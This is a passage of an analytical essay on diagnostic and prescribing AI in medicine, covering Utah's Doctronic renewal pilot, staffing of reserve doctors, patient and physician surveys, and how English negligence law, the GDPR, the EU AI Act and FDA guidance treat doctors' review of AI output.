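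Agreement between the AI and the reviewer also doesn't account for information that both lack. Doctronic's doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the pilot's suspension in April, objected that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A doctor who renews a prescription in person may notice swollen ankles or hear that the tablets cause dizziness. Doctors may not do this often, and a fair trial would compare patients' health under both systems.

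The early stages include too few renewals to rule out rare dangerous errors. If reviewers find no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of cases). After 1,250 renewals with no such error, the upper limit is about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400. Later, if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals will include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10% sample will contain about one of them.

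The results so far show little about what happens once doctors stop approving each prescription. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients whom it refers unnecessarily, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then have been measured on a different system.

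### How many doctors need to practise

Utah's plan depends on doctors even after they stop reviewing most prescriptions. If there is a severe adverse event or critical failure, the autonomous service must pause and every prescription must go back to a doctor. That is easy with a few hundred prescriptions a month, but with 100,000 the company would need, at short notice, far more doctors than it employs to check a sample.

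Checking an AI takes a different number of people than replacing it during a failure. To check it, a hospital could have doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answers. If the AI makes 10,000 diagnoses a month and each doctor can do 100 of these checks, five doctors can cover 5% of the cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, those 500 cases will include about 50 errors, enough to reveal a pattern. If it is right 99.9% of the time, they will include about one error every two months, and the doctors would do better to concentrate on unusual patients and cases where a second AI disagrees.

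The hospital needs enough doctors in reserve for the patients who can't wait until the system is running again. That number depends on how long failures last and how urgent the cases are, and hardly at all on the AI's accuracy when it works. A second AI from another company could cover many failures, but not a power cut or a fault that both systems share.

Nobody has established how much unaided work keeps a doctor good enough for either job. The Polish study suggests that hospitals shouldn't assume some unaided work is enough, so they would have to test these doctors regularly without AI. Doctors can practice without depriving patients of the more accurate system by writing down their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the AI works during the examination.

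None of this requires every doctor to diagnose every patient independently. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If patients there had to wait for a doctor's diagnosis before getting the AI's, many would get no diagnosis at all. A country could instead have a smaller group of doctors regularly diagnose without AI, provided it also trains their successors. The lung cancer experiments suggest that trainees can learn with an AI's help, but a hospital could find out whether they had learned enough only by having them work without it.

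## What patients, professional bodies and the law ask for

A hospital might get more diagnoses right by leaving most cases to AI and keeping a small group of doctors in practice. It would still need patients to accept this arrangement, doctors to work under it, and courts and regulators to allow it.

### What patients say

Most patients want to know when AI plays a part in their care. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), a position paper of the American College of Physicians (ACP), cites a December 2019 survey of 926 people. About 96% thought it important to be told when an AI program had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5% thought so when the role was small. In the same survey, 91.5% worried about misdiagnosis, and about 70% worried about breaches of privacy or less time with clinicians.

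In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable, but only 27% expected AI to increase the number of mistakes, so at least a third of the sample was uncomfortable without expecting more mistakes. Fifty-seven per cent expected AI to make the relationship between patients and providers worse.

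People divide more evenly when they have to choose. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans to imagine needing a diagnosis and to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Of these, 53% chose the specialist and 47% chose the AI clinic. The odds of choosing the AI clinic rose by about half if the imagined family doctor explained that the AI was more accurate.

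Studies disagree on whether people value accuracy or explanation more in medical AI. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six features. A doctor's final responsibility for the decision carried 46.8% of the total weight in their choices, an explanation of the decision 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. Accuracy, the type of decision and the severity of the disease together carried about 11%.

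Van der Veer and colleagues got nearly the opposite result the same year in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They convened two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, who spent five days studying the subject and then voted on systems that differed in accuracy and explanation. The jurors favoured accuracy in the medical scenarios, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the non-medical ones.

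The weights in the Danish survey depend on the options people were offered. If the imaginary systems differ only a little in accuracy, accuracy will look unimportant. The jurors had days to consider what they would give up for an explanation, so their votes are better evidence about that trade-off, although there were only 36 jurors. The Danes most wanted a responsible doctor, but a doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis without reaching it through her own reasoning.

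These preferences don't settle what doctors owe their patients. Some people want a doctor's own judgement because they believe it is more accurate, and they may change their minds when they learn otherwise, as some of the Americans offered an AI clinic apparently did. Others may want it even if it leads to more wrong diagnoses. That is a good reason to let them have it, and Daneshvar and colleagues describe focus groups in which participants asked for a right to opt out of AI. But their preference doesn't show that doctors owe the same thing to patients who would rather have the more accurate diagnosis, or that a public health service must pay for a doctor's own judgement. Nearly all these answers predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they may be a poor guide to what patients want now.

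### What doctors and their associations say

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a Sermo survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight.

For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma. The answers fell under four themes: how a doctor interacts with the AI, who is responsible, whether the AI's output can be explained, and the mindset that working with it requires. They conclude that diagnosing melanoma combines prediction and judgement, which a doctor working alone mixes together. When a doctor uses AI, the AI provides the prediction and the doctor makes the judgement.

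This resembles the earlier division between estimating the probability of disease and deciding whether to treat, and here too the doctor could do her part without making her own prediction. But the study is weak evidence of what dermatologists in general think, because 11 of the 17 worked at one private clinic where the interviewer was a director, and the researchers already believed that AI should not replace decision-makers. Physicians interviewed for *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* also worried about who is responsible when AI influences a decision.

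*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework that the American Medical Association published in August 2026, lists clinical judgement among five "enduring responsibilities" of doctors. Much of it states commitments without arguing for them. For example, it predicts that patients will keep relying on doctors for synthesis, discernment and accountability that technology alone cannot provide, but it offers no evidence that AI is worse at synthesis.

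The framework does make one argument, that the profession must preserve independent expertise so that doctors can exercise judgement, oversee the technology and answer for it as it becomes more capable. Like the reserve of practised doctors described earlier, this does not require every doctor to diagnose every patient without AI. The framework does not even aim to preserve every task doctors perform today, and under it, doctors are expected to help decide which responsibilities technology can safely support.

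In June, the AMA's delegates had adopted firmer policies. The AMA reports that they want AI to be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and want explainability standards for software that advises doctors. When insurers use AI to refuse coverage, the delegates also want them to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind the refusal. The demand on insurers is better justified, because however accurate an insurer's system is, a patient can't contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it.

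The ACP explains its position more fully. Daneshvar and colleagues accept that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but they hold that a physician's training and observations must remain central, because flawed data can lead an AI to flawed answers that mislead doctors. This argument rests on accuracy, and their own evidence weakens it. They report that experts rely too much on automated systems as often as beginners do, and that training hardly helps. If so, doctors may not catch the flawed answers.

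In August 2026, ACP (2026) announced a new ethics paper. One of its four positions, which RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) reproduces, is that AI should promote and not replace "physician-independent clinical judgment". The paper offers at least two arguments for this:

- AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).
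- Doctors who lose their skills can no longer catch the errors of automated systems, and patients come to harm, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

The accountability argument holds no matter how accurate AI becomes, but a doctor can be accountable for a diagnosis without having reached it alone. The argument about skill loss weakens as AI errors become rarer.

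The ACP would also limit autonomous AI to rare decisions of low risk and low complexity, with a clinician always available. This restriction makes sense only if doctors' review prevents serious errors, which hospitals would have to test. Suppose that an AI alone misses 5 heart attacks in 100 and a doctor who reviews its answers misses 8. Requiring review would then cause 3 more missed heart attacks in every 100, and the requirement would apply to the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

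The ACP asks for less explanation than its language about judgement suggests. According to epocrates, it wants doctors to be able to tell a patient what the system is for and whether its results hold for someone like her, as they already do with trial findings. Doctors can do this even if they can't see how the system reaches its results.

### How English law judges a diagnosis

In England, a wrong diagnosis is negligent only if the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably competent doctor. A patient who sues has to prove that it did, and that this probably caused the harm.

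The leading case is *Bolam* (1957). A hospital gave a man electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and the convulsions severely injured him. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use such precautions. The hospital won because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube, and the defendants won because the court found the experts' reasons defensible.

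While competent doctors disagree about AI, *Bolam* can protect a doctor whether or not they follow it. Under *Bolitho*, though, if the evidence for a system became overwhelming, a judge could find that refusing to use it had no logical basis, however many doctors still refused.

A separate rule governs what doctors must tell patients. In *Montgomery* (2015), a doctor had not told a woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose reasonable alternatives and material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Surveys of patients have some legal relevance here, because the test depends on what patients care about rather than what doctors usually say.

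*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, by the legal scholar Amelie Berz, applies this rule to AI. If doctors know that a system is less reliable for a group the patient belongs to, her higher risk of misdiagnosis may be material. If nobody has tested the system on that group, there may be nothing specific to disclose. On its own, the rule would therefore reward hospitals for not testing. Berz adds that relying on a system that has not been validated for certain groups could itself be negligent, which would partly remove that incentive.

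### Whether the more accurate machine becomes compulsory

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. They feared that doctors would come under pressure to delegate diagnosis entirely, and that people would then struggle to audit machines that learn from records produced by other machines. They therefore proposed changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

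A formula from American law shows why the prediction is plausible. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose that consulting an AI costs £10 per patient and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 patients, and that each missed cancer counts as a £100,000 loss. The expected loss prevented, P × L, is then £50 per patient, five times the cost, so a doctor who does not consult the AI seems negligent.

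Berz denies that statistical superiority alone can create such a duty. English courts weigh risks and burdens without applying Hand's formula, and Berz doubts that anyone could estimate the numbers it requires. A doctor can't tell how likely an opaque system is to be wrong about a particular patient. She also can't tell whether it outperforms her, since a system that beats the average doctor may not beat her. A good average may also hide worse results for minorities.

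The point about the particular doctor fits badly with the rest of negligence law, which Berz describes as objective. Courts compare a defendant with a reasonably competent doctor, and a defendant who falls below that standard can't excuse herself by saying she did her best. If competent doctors do worse than the AI, it is hard to see why a doctor should escape a duty to use it by suggesting, without evidence, that she might be the exception. Doctors also commonly act on averages, since guidelines rest on trials that report them.

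Berz is more convincing about who should judge the evidence. A single doctor can't assess training data or recheck a system's error rates, but an institution can. Berz therefore proposes that a duty to use an AI arises only if a regulator has approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about it. This information comes in two stages:

- *Pre-deployment transparency* covers what doctors should know before they adopt a system, such as its purpose, the origin of its data and the limits of its performance.
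- *Post-deployment interpretability* covers what they should be able to learn about a single answer. A screen might show a 72% risk of cancer together with the size and growth of the lump that drove the estimate, its margin of uncertainty, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data.

A doctor who does not use such a tool would have to give a reason other than unease, for example that the tool was unavailable, the patient refused it, or the case was outside its scope.

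The first stage is easy to defend and requires much the same information as Theunissen and Browning's institutional explanation. The second is harder to justify. Berz would let heat maps and SHAP values satisfy it, although these only approximate what a system did and often fail to reveal its mistakes. On Berz's view, even if trials proved that an endorsed but uninterpretable system found many more cancers than doctors do, a doctor who ignored its warning would not have breached a duty to follow it, and a patient whose cancer she missed might have no claim. Berz does soften the requirement for grave conditions, where an answer without a visible rationale may at least oblige the doctor to investigate further, for example by ordering a test after a warning of cancer.

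The two sides partly agree. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expect a duty to use AI only once it is demonstrably better than doctors. Berz accepts that following an AI could become part of ordinary competent practice, and that doctors would then need to justify departing from it. They differ mainly on whether proof of accuracy is enough or whether doctors must also be able to interpret each answer.

Following the AI can also lead to a lawsuit. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI missed a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the system, relying on it would normally count as reasonable, unless she had used it outside its scope or ignored other evidence. Records could decide the case. In *Keefe*, the court treated the claimant's evidence more generously because a shipping company had failed to take required noise measurements. A court may similarly hold it against a hospital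 if it did not log what its AI recommended and what the doctor did about it.

### European rules on oversight and explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right has exceptions, but under some of them people can still have a person intervene and can contest the decision. People can also request meaningful information about the logic involved.

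The EU's Court of Justice has clarified these rights in two cases about credit checks. In 2023 it held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A diagnosis may therefore still count as automated if a doctor simply approves whatever an AI recommends. In 2025 the court held that a company can't satisfy a request for information by handing over a complex formula. The company must explain clearly which personal data it used and how, and saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A hospital could work this out for many opaque systems by changing the inputs and observing how the answers change.

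The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. A doctor in this role could do most of this without first diagnosing the patient herself, but she would need some grounds for overriding a particular answer.

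Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output. The explanation covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the system's inner workings. The right applies only to listed uses, which include emergency triage but not most medical devices. A patient triaged with AI in an emergency department might therefore have a right to an explanation that a woman whose mammogram was read by AI would not have.

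The high-risk rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

### What American regulators expect doctors to review

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) comes closest to asking for a doctor's own judgement. It explains when a program that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, the program must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must support the doctor's decision instead of directing it, and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she relies primarily on her own judgement.

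To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the program generally works, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The program should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Most of this is evidence about the system rather than about how it reached a particular answer, though the FDA adds that it helps to see how the logic applied to the patient.

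The doctor must also have time for the review. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation. A program that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to accept whatever it suggests.

This condition applies to software, not to doctors. A program that fails it is still legal, but the FDA oversees it as a device. Review by a doctor and review by a regulator can therefore partly substitute for each other, and the regulator oversees the systems whose answers are hardest for doctors to check, such as those that read images. The FDA may move further in this direction. Axios reports that in August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians. Medical schools and licensing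 boards test what doctors can do, without requiring an explanation of how their brains do it.

### A recall that rests on the AI alone

The rules differ in who must provide reasons or information, and about what.

| Rule | Who must provide it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | The doctor, supported by experts | Why a responsible doctor could have made this decision |
| *Montgomery* | The doctor | Material risks and reasonable alternatives |
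| GDPR | The organisation responsible for an automated decision | How it used the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer | What overseers need to understand and override the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| FDA guidance | The developer, if it wants the exemption | The basis for the program's recommendations |

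None of these rules requires the doctor in the opening example to see anything suspicious in the mammogram herself before recalling the woman for tests. If the AI's flag were her only reason, she could point out in an English court that about one in seven flagged women has cancer, which gives the recall a logical basis. To obtain valid consent to a biopsy, the doctor would have to describe its risks and alternatives, and she should mention that most flagged women do not have cancer. In the United States, the system would count as a medical device because it reads images, so the FDA's condition about independent review would not apply.

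Her own reading matters much more if she decides against a recall and the woman turns out to have cancer. If NICE had endorsed the system, Berz's approach would require a clinically reasoned explanation for departing from its advice. "The image looked normal to me" might not be enough, because the system's value lies in finding cancers that look normal to doctors. Her explanation would be stronger if she could show that the system had marked an old scar that had not changed in years.

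The law would therefore demand more reasoning from a doctor who overrules an endorsed AI than from one who follows it. This protects patients when the AI is usually right in such disagreements. But it also gives a doctor who has noticed a real exception a reason to keep quiet, because if she turns out to be wrong, she is safer in court having followed the AI than having overruled it.
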